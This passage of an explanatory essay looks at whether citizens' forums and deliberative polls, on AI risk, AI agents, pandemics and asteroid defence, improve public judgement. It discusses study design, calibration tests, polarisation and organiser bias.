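A forum succeeds when people use the evidence better, which could mean raising their estimates, lowering them or leaving them unchanged, while persuasion succeeds when listeners adopt the speaker's view. The Harvard event had some features of a forum, including counterarguments and audience questions. But nobody who held the opposing view was there to defend it, and participants had no balanced briefing or small-group discussions.

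Newcomers and experts arrived with similar estimates, which then diverged. If the experts were the better judges, the event moved newcomers' estimates in the wrong direction, but the experts were self-described and could also have been mistaken. Confidence also rose most among newcomers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after they had spent about an hour on a question that specialists disagree about. Kestin and Soares think the link between higher estimates and greater confidence shows that people were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive and misleading talk could produce the same pattern.

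To test whether a forum improves calibration, some of its questions need known answers. A forum on an asteroid with a 3% risk of impact could recruit some people who think the risk is zero and others who think it is 40%. If discussion helps, the first group's estimates should rise and the second group's should fall. Suppose four people start at 0%, 1%, 40% and 50% and finish at 2%, 3%, 5% and 6%. All four end up closer to 3%, but their average drops from about 23% to 4%, which might look like a failure to anyone hoping to raise concern.

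For AI, organisers could ask participants to forecast whether particular events will happen within a few months. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. If participants scored better than a control group over many such questions, this would show that their judgement had improved, though not necessarily about extinction.

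Organisers could also vary the speakers. If one audience hears only Soares and ends with an estimate of 70%, while a similar audience hears only a sceptic and ends with 10%, the estimates mainly reflect which speaker each audience heard. If people who hear both speakers reach similar final estimates whichever goes first, at least the speaking order is not determining those estimates.

Finally, a fair test of discussion needs a group that receives only the briefing. Without that group, any improvement might come entirely from the reading, in which case an organisation could save money by posting the briefing to everyone instead of holding discussions.

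### Forums on AI and pandemics

The largest AI forums come closer to this design than the Harvard event, but they have dealt with everyday uses of AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on regulating algorithms that help make decisions about work, healthcare and housing. The poll compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with control groups of 273 and 67.

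A month later Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people in the United States and India to discuss AI agents. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses with safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action before it became final. A simple question about support for AI agents would not have shown that the risk participants would accept depended on safeguards.

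Stanford and Meta had earlier held forums on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Another 1,108 controls only answered the surveys, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the briefing. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports on a later forum with about 1,000 controls. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84% after that forum. Deliberative polls can also make people more optimistic about AI, whereas the Harvard audience became more worried. Discussing AI therefore doesn't always move opinion in the same direction, and the effect depends heavily on the topic and materials.

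The Swiss assembly came closer to addressing catastrophe. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, while 81% worried about malicious use. After four days, the 40 participants made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. The survey figures predate the discussion, so they cannot show whether it increased or reduced worry.

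*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which is a different task from diagnosing an urgent technical problem. The distinction also applies to pandemics. In 2005, US health officials and partner organisations asked citizens and interest groups who should get scarce vaccine first in a flu pandemic. Participants ranked keeping society functioning above reducing individual deaths. Specialists have no special authority over that choice, but citizens could not have estimated how likely the pandemic was.

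Separating questions of fact from questions about what risks people would accept would have helped in 1976. A forum could have considered how much evidence that swine flu was spreading people wanted before accepting a vaccine with unknown side effects. That could have helped answer Russell Alexander's question about when to store the vaccine instead of using it, though the forum could not have discovered whether the virus would spread beyond Fort Dix.

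### Groups, organisers and everyone else

Discussion can make a group more extreme as well as better informed. Xia and Wang describe group polarisation as people's tendency to adopt more extreme positions after talking with like-minded peers. For example, six people who each put a risk at about 20% might have different reasons for worry, and raise their estimates to 40% after hearing one another's reasons but no counterarguments.

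*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements by 617 people in 116 discussion groups, using a language model to help classify them. When participants spoke in favour of a proposal, their group tended to move towards it. This link was stronger when they justified their views well, but not when they offered new arguments. People may therefore be responding to reasons rather than simply following the majority. However, a well-argued case can still contain a wrong probability, and the researchers did not randomly assign arguments to groups.

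The votes of the 186 participants in the NASA forums were not all independent. Across the four-year scenarios, participants cast 11 votes for conventional weapons, an option the organisers had not listed, and all 11 came from one table. Collecting private estimates before the discussion, as Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend for experts, would help show how much people influence one another. Seating people with high and low estimates together would also make each group less likely to hear only one side.

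Organisers can influence the result through the briefing they give participants. NASA helped to write the briefing for its own forums, and one participant said the cards seemed to favour the boulder mission. The civil defence card mentioned the risk of causing unnecessary panic, and some participants then gave panic as a concern. But participants also raised concerns of their own. Tomblin and colleagues counted 28 kinds of concern in people's written reasons, and 18 of them had not appeared in the briefing.

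The forum on AI agents raises a similar question, because its partners included Meta, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in selling AI. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. That is a useful safeguard, but a fair briefing on how companies should deploy agents still leaves out whether they should deploy them at all. Letting outside critics help choose the forum's questions would address this better than having them check the briefing.

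Even a well-run forum changes the views of very few people. ECAST also held the asteroid discussion online to widen it, but only 32 people actively took part in the moderated discussions there. Jason Kessler, the former NASA programme executive, says the agency held no more such forums because nobody had the job of organising them. *Bridging the Expert and Citizen Divide* (2017), by the forums' organisers, credits them with influencing later projects on climate resilience and nuclear waste, but Mahmud Farooque of ECAST says other science agencies have not used such forums to inform their programme decisions.

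A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent UK assembly on AI, which would give citizens a regular way to reach ministers.

AI models might let many more people question a warning. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes that a model should influence users as a deliberative poll on the same topic would. In an experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and the participants' views tended to shift in the same direction as those of people in earlier deliberative polls. The experiment measured opinions about policy, so it does not show that a chatbot would leave people with an accurate estimate of a catastrophe's probability.

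A panel can more directly help people who don't attend a forum by holding it before publishing a warning and using the questions to improve the text. In Phoenix and Boston, people raised unprompted concerns about radiation from a nuclear blast and the effect of regional alerts on property values. An agency planning to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear explosion could say in its first announcement how far from Earth the explosion would take place, which would answer the question that troubled Gamez for millions of readers.
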